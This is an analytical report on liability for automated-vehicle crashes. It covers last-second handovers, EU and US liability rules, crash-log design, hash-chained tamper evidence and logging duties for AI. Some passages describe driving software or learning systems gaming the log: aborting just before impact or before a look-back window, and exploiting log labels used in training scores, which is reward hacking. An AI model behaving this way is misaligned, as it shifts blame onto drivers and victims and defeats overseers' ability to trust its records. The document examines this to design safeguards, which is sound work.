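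In July 2025, 36 US states and the District of Columbia had laws on testing or operating automated vehicles, according to Nolo's *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?*. *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* (Hubbard and Starger, 2025) calls the result "an incoherent patchwork". The federal government had provided only voluntary guidance by 2024 (Ng, 2024, *Back in the Driver's Seat*). No state had adopted the ten-second period from the UN lane-keeping rules when Widen and Koopman wrote their *Jurist* article in 2023.

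Some state laws could even increase the reward for a late handover. Florida's traffic law treats an automated driving system as the car's operator "when engaged", with no transition period. If a court read that literally, a Level 3 system that aborted one second before impact would no longer be the operator. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* says that Oklahoma makes the computer itself responsible, although a computer has no money and can't be a defendant.

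Koopman describes another manipulation that relies on job titles. In his thought experiment, a remote worker watching a video feed presses "go" at a red light, and the car crashes. The worker is plainly a driver. The company then changes the job title to "remote assistant" and describes the command as advice to the AI. The system is unchanged, but the company can now argue that no human was driving, which would leave the victim with only a product claim. A Waymo robotaxi did run a red light in January 2024 after a wrong command from a remote operator. A rule that makes the manufacturer responsible for the car's driving, including any remote help, would make the job title irrelevant.

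### Making manufacturers disclose what they know

The European Union is changing how claimants prove a defect. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Claimants must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

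A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the evidence in a form that people can understand. That would help against tactics like Tesla's in the Florida case, where it produced 123,000 pages four days before a hearing.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone hid evidence intentionally. Under the US federal rule on lost data, a court can tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if the court finds that the party intended to keep it from the other side.

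The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. According to the directive's preamble, the first case includes products that lack logging equipment the law requires. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely.

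These rules raise the chance that a claimant can prove what a late handover did (q in the earlier calculation). This matters especially in Europe, where courts rarely award punitive damages. In the worked example without punitive damages, manipulation became unprofitable only when claimants could prove it in more than 37.5% of cases.

The directive also limits what a manufacturer gains by blaming someone else. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced. In the running example, the injured person was in the stationary vehicle, so the driver counts as a third party. Once the victim proves a defect, the manufacturer owes the whole amount even if the driver was also careless.

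Fault can still affect who pays, however. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the driver or the driver's insurer, and the entry "driver in control" could help it do so. If the injured person is the driver, the driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. The reward for a late handover remains in both cases, though it is smaller than under comparative fault in the United States.

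The disclosure rule covers only evidence that a manufacturer has. A company could respond by recording less, unless a law requires the data. Claimants must also be able to learn that the evidence exists, and in *Benavides* that took an expert. A European court would face the same factual dispute before it could presume a defect.

Manufacturers worry that claimants will use disclosure to search for trade secrets or to force settlements of weak claims. The rules address this by requiring claims to be plausible and disclosure to be proportionate, and courts must protect confidential information. After a crash, a claimant may need only a minute of logs and an explanation of the entries. A request for all the software's source code would be much harder to justify.

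### Making the manufacturer pay whoever was at fault

Strict liability for the whole harm fixes the manufacturer's share at 100%, so the manufacturer can reduce what it pays only by preventing crashes or making them less severe. In the earlier comparison, this rule made the late handover a loss for the manufacturer. However, that result assumes the manufacturer pays even if the automation was off at impact.

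A badly drafted strict liability rule would more than double the reward for a late handover. Suppose the manufacturer is strictly liable only if the automation was on at impact, and ordinary comparative fault applies otherwise. Under the old design in the worked example, the automation brakes until impact and the manufacturer pays $10,000 per car a year. Under the new design, the automation aborts just before impact, so the manufacturer pays only 20% of $12,000, or $2,400. The late handover then saves the manufacturer $7,600 instead of $3,600.

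A look-back window removes the reward for a late handover. If the manufacturer is liable whenever the automation was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, handing over one second before impact doesn't change who is liable. The automation could still hand over 31 seconds before a possible crash, but it can rarely predict one that early, and few people would buy a car that handed over so readily. The window would also make the manufacturer pay for some crashes that a driver causes alone after taking over. The law could allow a defence for those cases, but that would bring back part of the dispute over fault.

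No-fault compensation goes further by taking most injury claims out of the courts. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a scheme for automated cars based on workers' compensation. Under that system, employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove negligence, and in exchange workers generally can't sue them. The article argues that this system promotes safety and compensates people better than lawsuits did.

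If every manufacturer funds a scheme like this through the same levy per car, none of them gains by shifting blame, but they also have little to gain from preventing crashes. The levy could instead depend on each manufacturer's crash record. The $400 brake upgrade in the worked example prevents $1,000 of harm, so a manufacturer would buy it if the levy charged it for more than 40% of the harm its cars caused. But manufacturers would then have a reason to keep crashes off their records, so the scheme would also need a look-back window.

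Critics of both schemes say that drivers will become careless if the manufacturer always pays. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users do become less attentive as the system becomes more capable, which partly supports this concern. But drivers would still risk injury, prosecution and the loss of their licence. A manufacturer that pays for careless supervision also has a strong reason to detect and discourage it, for instance by locking out drivers like McGee for longer.

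Some extra carelessness need not outweigh the benefit. In a hypothetical example that Robertson quotes, crashes fall by 35% when 10% of drivers supervise badly. If 20% supervised badly, crashes would still fall by 20%, and the benefit would disappear only if a third did.

Lawmakers can also punish the driver without rewarding the manufacturer. They could fine a driver for using a phone, or make the driver pay a fixed amount after a crash, without reducing what the manufacturer owes. The driver would then have a reason to pay attention, and the manufacturer would have no reason to make an attentive driver look careless.

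The other common objection is that full liability would delay technology that saves lives. This can happen even when the automation is safer, because human drivers often don't pay for all the harm they cause. In the worked example, each crash causes $10 million of harm and the driver is insured for $1 million. Suppose a manually driven car crashes twice as often as the automated one, with a yearly probability of 0.0020. Its insurer pays an average of $2,000 a year, while the manufacturer of the safer car pays $10,000. If both costs are passed on to the buyer, the more dangerous car looks $8,000 a year cheaper.

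Few crashes cause $10 million of harm, so the comparison exaggerates the problem, but the distortion is real. Lawmakers could reduce it by requiring human drivers to carry more insurance, or by limiting what an automated car's manufacturer pays per crash, as the German Act does for keepers. A limit would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst crashes, so more insurance for everyone is the better remedy where voters will accept it.

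Uncertain liability can also cause delay. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that the existing European framework holds back innovation, and propose naming a single responsible party in advance. Similarly, in testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) attributed the earlier European launch of Mercedes' Level 3 system to the UN regulation, which specified the requirements the company had to meet.

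The growth of robotaxis suggests that companies can expand without a driver to blame. Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, which describes Waymo's safety record as the strongest evidence for any commercial system of this kind. This is only partial evidence about a strict rule, because Waymo can still blame other road users and isn't strictly liable for every crash. Waymo is also well funded, and a smaller company might not find affordable insurance.

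Manufacturers that can't shift blame might try to limit payments in other ways. In his testimony, Koopman warned that forced private arbitration can reduce what injured people receive and keep evidence of defects from the public. Any strict-liability or no-fault scheme would need to stop companies from avoiding it through contracts.

### The one-second handover under each rule

The table applies these rules to the running example, a Level 2 abort followed by a crash that injures someone in another vehicle.

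| Rule | Who pays the injured person | Effect of the abort on the manufacturer's bill |
|---|---|---|
| US comparative fault | Driver and manufacturer, by fault share | Lowers it if the jury believes the driver was in control all along |
| Computer driver with a ten-second period | Manufacturer, perhaps with the driver | None |
| Inattention treated as a defect | Manufacturer | None, if inattention can't also reduce its share |
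| German keeper liability | Keeper's insurer | May weaken the insurer's claim against the manufacturer |
| UK law for cars that aren't self-driving | Usually the driver's insurer | May weaken a claim against the manufacturer |
| EU directive | Manufacturer in full, once a defect is proved | May help it recover money from the driver's insurer |
| Strict liability only if automation is on at impact | Driver, perhaps with the manufacturer | Lowers it sharply |
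| Strict liability with a 30-second look-back | Manufacturer | None |
| No-fault fund with an equal levy | The fund | None |

"None" means the changed log entry doesn't help the manufacturer. If the abort also makes crashes more frequent or more severe, the manufacturer pays more under the computer-driver rule, the inattention rule and strict liability with a look-back, but hardly any more under an equal levy.

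The results in Germany and the UK would change if the car had an approved Level 3 system. A takeover request one second before impact would not leave the "sufficient" time that German law requires, and a UK regulator should not authorise a car that gave so little notice. In both countries the insurer would have a stronger claim against the manufacturer if it could prove when the request came.

Widen and Koopman's rule probably offers the best balance for Level 2. It removes the benefit of a last-second abort, still holds drivers responsible when they should obviously have intervened, and doesn't make manufacturers pay for crashes that no reasonable driver could have avoided. Strict liability with a look-back window is harder to manipulate and needs fewer expert witnesses, but it depends more on affordable insurance. Under either rule, a court needs to know when the automation stopped, and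 under the ten-second rule it also needs to know when the automation first warned the driver, so a log that records only "driver in control" is not enough.

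## What must a crash log contain so that no party can shape it?

A rule that gives drivers ten seconds to take over works only if someone can later prove when those seconds began. A reliable log has to protect that proof from the manufacturer, the driver and the driving software. The manufacturer has a reason to distort it, and a driver may want to erase evidence of speeding. Software trained to avoid fault could change what the log records by driving differently before a crash.

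### When recording starts and how far back it goes

Most crash recorders overwrite their data unless something triggers them to save it. If the trigger required the automation to be on at impact, an abort one second earlier would leave no recording. The US event-data rule, 49 CFR Part 563, avoids this problem because its triggers don't depend on whether a person or the automation was driving. Under NHTSA's definitions, a recording starts when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag or similar device deploys.

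However, that trigger can miss serious crashes. For example, a 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h. A recorder should also save data after an automatic emergency call, very hard braking or any contact that the car's sensors detect. It should still keep the physical trigger, because software that decides what counts as a contact could also miss one.

The recording must also start early enough to capture what the driver did before the crash. In the study behind NHTSA's extension of the recording time from 5 to 20 seconds, the shorter recordings missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of road departures. The researchers then looked at longer records from ordinary driving and found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases.

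Even a 20-second recording is shorter than the 30 seconds before impact that NHTSA checks when it counts crashes involving automation. If the automation stopped 25 seconds before impact, the crash would count, but the recorder would not show the change of control. One fix is for the car to keep a short entry for every change of control over several months, and save detailed measurements only for the 30 seconds or so before a crash. Control changes only a few times on most trips, so this would take less storage than keeping everything for longer.

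A log should also show whether it is complete. Part 563 requires a field recording whether the recorder saved the complete file, because a crash can cut the power before the data reach permanent memory. The rule also requires recorders to lock data against overwriting, but only for crashes in which an airbag deployed.

### Measurements and the software's conclusions

"Driver attentive" and "override" are labels that software assigns based on sensor measurements, and they can be wrong. BlueCruise classified a driver as attentive although other evidence, including her failure to react and a photograph that probably shows her holding a phone, suggested that she wasn't. A log should therefore store the sensor measurements alongside the labels.

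Part 563 distinguishes the driver's actions from the software's well for the pedals. NHTSA defines "service brake on" as the driver pressing the brake pedal, so the field doesn't change merely because the software brakes. If the car slows sharply while the pedal is untouched, a reader can infer that something other than the driver slowed it. The steering data are less useful because manufacturers don't have to record them, and because the field gives the angle of the steering wheel, which can change when either the driver or the automation steers. Recording how much force the driver's hands apply to the wheel would help to show which of them was steering.

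The log should also contain what the software requested and what the car did. Ford's module stored requests for collision warnings but not the warnings themselves. The same gap could matter for braking. If the software requested full braking and the car barely slowed, the cause may be worn brakes or an icy road. If the software never requested full braking, the cause is more likely to be in the automation.

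Finally, the log should give a reason for each change of control, such as "driver pressed brake", "sensor fault" or "no safe path found". The software assigns the reason, so the log should also contain the measurement behind it and the threshold it crossed. Readers could then reject "steering override" as the reason if the driver's hands applied almost no force. They could also see whether the manufacturer had set the threshold so low that a startled grip on the wheel counted as taking over.

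### One clock for every entry

The order of events in the last second before a crash may decide who was at fault, but US recorders aren't designed to establish that order. The tables in NHTSA's 2026 rule allow a reading labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and impact itself. Ten readings a second will show the order of events within the recording more clearly, but the tolerance for matching them to the moment of impact remains.

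The UN regulation on event data recorders leaves out the date and time of the crash, the car's location and information about the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. These omissions protect privacy but make it harder to match the recording to a phone record or a manufacturer's server log.

All the modules in a car should use the same clock, accurate to a few hundredths of a second, and log any correction to it. Otherwise readers could misjudge the order of events, as with the BlueCruise override entries.

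### Who holds the log

Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading event data recorders commercially available. The rule did not cover BlueCruise's own modules, so investigators needed Ford's help to read them. A good log would be readable with a standard tool, and the manufacturer would have to publish what each entry means.

Even after a thorough public investigation, an injured person who sues still needs the underlying data. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) notes that US law prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident.

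Giving the only copy to the car's owner would not solve the problem, because the owner may be the driver at fault. A vehicle-technology group of the engineers' association IEEE also warned NHTSA, in comments on the 2026 rule, that outsiders could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data. It is safer for parties with opposing interests, such as the manufacturer and the driver's insurer, to hold copies. They then need a way to tell whether anyone has changed a copy.

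### How a hash chain reveals later changes

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can, in practice, find different data that give the same one. In a hash chain, the car calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a toy version, each kind of entry has a code number. The fingerprint starts at zero. For each new entry, the car multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the entry's code and keeps the last two digits.

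| Entry | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 11 | 0 × 3 + 11 = 11 | 11 |
| No safe path found | 25 | 11 × 3 + 25 = 58 | 58 |
| Abort | 42 | 58 × 3 + 42 = 216 | 16 |
| Impact | 60 | 16 × 3 + 60 = 108 | 08 |

Suppose someone later changes "abort" to "override", which has the code 47. The third calculation now gives 221, so the fingerprint should be 21, but the log still contains 16. If the forger corrects that too, the fourth fingerprint becomes 23 instead of 08. Deleting the abort entry would also break the chain, because the last fingerprint would be 34.

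With this toy function, a forger could adjust another entry until the last two digits matched. Real functions have too many possible fingerprints for this to work. The widely used SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷.

But anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so the car must send its latest fingerprint to someone else before anybody has a reason to alter the log. If the driver's insurer already holds the fingerprint 08, a log that ends in 23 can't be the original. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes, and if the car mixes in a random number, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the trip. The car could send one every minute and another with its automatic emergency call.

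The log is most vulnerable in the entries written after the car sent its last fingerprint. If the crash destroys the antenna, those entries could include the abort. A tamper-resistant chip that signs each entry as the car writes it would help, provided that the manufacturer keeps no copy of the signing key.

A fingerprint held by an outside party also proves that a log existed. In *Benavides*, a fingerprint held by an insurer and dated three minutes after the crash would have given the plaintiffs much the same proof as their expert did, at almost no cost.

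A hash chain can't show that the entries were true or complete when the car wrote them. If the software aborts and writes "override", the chain will protect the false entry. If the software never writes "no safe path found", the chain won't reveal the omission. Jurors may even trust a misleading entry more because an expert has told them that nobody tampered with it. Only separate measurements, such as the force on the steering wheel, can expose an entry that was wrong from the start.

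### What the existing rules require

The NTSB has been asking for better automation data since it investigated a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer. In 2017 it asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need, including who or what was in control and how often and for how long each acted. It also asked NHTSA to make sure that new cars recorded those data and that investigators could readily get them.

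Neither did so. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the government's regulatory plans for autumn 2024 included a first step towards adding automation data to Part 563, but NHTSA dropped that step in 2025. The NTSB then closed its 2017 recommendations as "unacceptable action" and replaced them.

The new recommendation on recording is H-26-3, which the NTSB (2026) sent to NHTSA on 14 April. It asks the agency to require all new cars capable of Level 2 to record at least:

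- whether the automation was available
- whether it was engaged, or refused to engage
- alerts to the driver
- faults in the automation and in related systems such as emergency braking and driver monitoring

A companion recommendation, H-26-2, would make these cars notify the manufacturer of any crash that NHTSA's reporting order covers. The NTSB asked for a response within 90 days, by 13 July.

About five weeks after the letter, NHTSA published its final rule on event data recorders, which delayed the 20-second requirement and added no automation data. NHTSA had proposed the rule the previous November, so it wasn't an answer to the NTSB. But the agency had already heard the same request from many commenters on the 20-second proposal, who said that new kinds of data would help investigators more than longer recordings of the old kinds. The agency replied that Congress had asked it only about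 recording length and that it might consider new fields later.

Requirements are broader in the EU, where event data recorders have been compulsory in all new passenger cars since July 2024 and must record the state of safety systems such as emergency braking and automatic steering. The NTSB points out that these requirements don't explicitly mention Level 2 systems but would in effect capture much of what they do.

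UNECE's Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires Level 3 cars to have a separate data store. The store records events rather than continuous measurements. These events include switching the system on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and collisions, each with a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. The data must survive a severe crash, and the store must be protected against tampering.

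Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car with a Level 3 or higher driving system to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for other people to receive the data if they need it for a legal claim. Unlike the manufacturer, the keeper usually has no interest in protecting the design.

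China's mandatory standard GB 44497, which took effect in January 2026, also covers Level 3 and above. It requires a log of events such as takeover requests, plus more detailed data from around a collision. IEEE 1616.1 is a voluntary standard for the same levels. Its supporters call its recorder a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine driving. The standard includes encrypted keys to stop outsiders from changing the data. In 2026, NHTSA declined to adopt it because doing so would have required a separate rulemaking.

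| Instrument | Cars covered | Automation data | Period | Who can get the data | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563 | Light vehicles with a recorder | None | 5 seconds, rising to 20 | Owner; others with consent or a legal exception | Binding, but recorders are optional |
| H-26-3 | New Level 2 cars | Availability, engagement, alerts, faults | Same as Part 563 | Same as Part 563 | Recommendation |
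| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Changes of control and takeover requests, with reasons | Until newer entries overwrite them | Depends on national law | Condition of approval |
| Section 63a | Level 3 and above | Changes of control, takeover requests, faults | Six months, or three years after an accident | Authorities and people with legal claims | Binding |
| GB 44497 | Level 3 and above | Events, plus detailed data around collisions | Varies by event | Anyone entitled under Chinese law | Binding |
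| IEEE 1616.1 | Levels 3 to 5 | Time-stamped changes between human and machine | Depends on how it is adopted | Owner and others with a legal right | Voluntary |

The biggest gap in crash-log requirements is at Level 2 in the United States, where the crashes with the best public evidence happened. The binding US rule doesn't cover automation data, and the standards that do mostly begin at Level 3.

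A UN working group agreed that the main purposes of the UN data store are to monitor safety and to identify when the automation was in control, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Its data can also serve as evidence of liability, but whether they are precise enough for that was a secondary concern.

These rules are still changing. The UN's vehicle forum approved guidance on data storage for automated driving in 2025, according to IGARR's *United Nations* (2025). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advises the UK government on which data a future UN regulation for automated driving should require. NHTSA is taking part in parallel work on a global regulation. If the United States votes for a global regulation that includes a data store, NHTSA must begin considering it for US cars.

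### A handover one second before impact

Suppose the car in the running example carried three of these recorders. In one version of the crash, the automation aborts one second before impact and the driver does nothing. In the other, the driver sees the stationary vehicle and brakes one second before impact, which overrides the automation.

| Recorder | Abort | Override | Can a reader tell them apart? |
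|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563, with 20 seconds of data | Speed nearly constant, brake pedal untouched | Brake pedal pressed, speed falling | No, because neither recording shows that the automation was ever on |
| Section 63a | Change of control, and perhaps a fault | Change of control | Only if the car also logged a fault |
| UN Regulation 157 | Perhaps a failure or takeover request, but no action by the driver | Switched off by braking | Usually, if the software labelled the event correctly |

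With only the Part 563 recording, it would look after the abort as if the driver had never reacted to an obvious obstacle, which is worse for the driver than having no recording. If the driver braked half a second after the abort, the recording would look the same as if the driver had overridden the system at that moment.

The German data would at least show that the automation was on until the last second, which is the most important fact missing from the entry "driver in control". A court could then ask the manufacturer why control changed.

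The UN format comes closest because it records why the system switched off. But every reason it can record is a driver action, such as braking or steering. The regulation expects a Level 3 system to request a takeover and keep driving rather than switch itself off, so a reader would have to infer an abort from the lack of a driver action. The format's time stamps are also in whole seconds. If a takeover request and a collision are stamped one second apart, the true interval could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. At 100 km/h, a car could travel anywhere from almost no distance to about 55 metres in that time.

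H-26-3 would put the automation's state in the same recorder as the pedal data. If the automation switched off while the driver wasn't touching the brake, a reader could rule out an override by braking. The recommendation's minimum fields don't include the reason for a change of control. Recording that reason for each change, along with the force on the steering wheel, would settle most of the remaining cases. NHTSA could include both, because the recommendation leaves room for other data.

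### Logging duties for AI in general

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system and follow its performance after it goes on sale. Companies that develop or use such a system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 12 doesn't directly govern cars in any case, because the Act leaves them mostly to vehicle law.

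Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but little of what they must contain. It lists required contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include how long those people looked at the match or what information the system gave them about its reliability. A name in the log, like the entry "approved by user", therefore doesn't establish that the person had a real chance to catch the mistake.

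The Act also leaves the logs largely in the custody of the companies whose conduct may be in question, and Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or outside copies. Technical standards could add such safeguards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common requirements and a shared way to describe logged events.

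For an AI agent that asks for approval, the equivalent of a good crash log would record the exact request the person saw, how long they took to answer, and what the agent then did. The software that runs the agent's tools, not the agent, should write these entries.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A detailed log can be used for surveillance. Records of where people drive and look could interest insurers, employers, the police and divorce lawyers. The German law limits this by requiring the data to be deleted after six months unless there was an accident, and US recorders overwrite what they capture unless a crash triggers them. Both are good models because investigators need many kinds of data about a very short period, not years of trips. Images of the driver could stay in the car and be deleted within a minute unless there is a crash. The entries for changes of control don't need to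 include a location.

Cost is a weaker objection to recording more data. NHTSA estimates that recording 20 seconds instead of 5 costs $0.87 per car if only the software changes and $2.20 if the hardware changes too. The extra data for all seven measurements take up 1.33 kilobytes per crash, assuming one byte per reading. On the same assumption, another 20 fields for automation, recorded ten times a second for 20 seconds, would need about 4 kilobytes.

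Manufacturers reply that memory is only part of the cost. General Motors told NHTSA that its newest recorder stores 46 kinds of data before a crash, and that recording them all at the new rate would take 8,260 bytes per event instead of about 720. NHTSA noted that the higher rate isn't required for data that manufacturers store voluntarily. A supplier association said the change would require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and possibly new crash tests, and that software has to be finished 18 months before production. These are good reasons to give manufacturers time, but they don't show that recording automation data would be unaffordable.

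A more serious problem is that US manufacturers can respond to a strict rule by removing the recorder. Their trade association warned that some might switch recorders off if they couldn't redesign them in time, and NHTSA gave this as one reason for the delay. The agency proposed making recorders compulsory in 2012 but withdrew the plan in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. That reasoning holds only while manufacturers want to keep recorders, and some may want to remove them if they start to produce evidence against the manufacturer.

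Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees the most detailed data, but not to shorten the log. The time of an abort and the force on a brake pedal reveal little about how the software works. The internal reason for an abort might reveal more, so the car could store a general reason, readable by anyone entitled to the log, and encrypt the technical details for a court or regulator. Under the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a manufacturer that wants a Level 3 car listed as self-driving already has to give details of how to download the car's stored data and how long the car keeps them.

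### Behaviour tuned to the log

Once manufacturers know which log entries matter in court, they may design cars to produce the favorable ones. If only the last 30 seconds before a crash count, the automation could hand over control just before that window. If a manufacturer fares best when the log gives "override" as the reason for a handover, its engineers could make overrides easier to trigger. A learning system could find the same shortcuts if its training score used the log's labels.

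Sanchirico's test for evidence, that it should be harder for careless parties to produce, suggests which log entries are hardest to exploit. A manufacturer can easily produce the label "driver warned", even half a second before impact. A recording of a warning eight seconds before impact, followed by steady braking, is hard to produce unless the car detected the obstacle early and slowed down. Courts and regulators should therefore give more weight to the timing of warnings and braking than to labels, and developers should keep the labels out of training scores.

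Logging every change of control, not just those before crashes, would also make tuning easier to detect. Regulators could compare aborts before crashes with near misses, where the same obstacles appeared but the car stopped in time. If the automation kept braking when it could still avoid the crash and gave up control only when it couldn't, with no system fault and no handoff to emergency braking, the innocent explanations would be much harder to believe.
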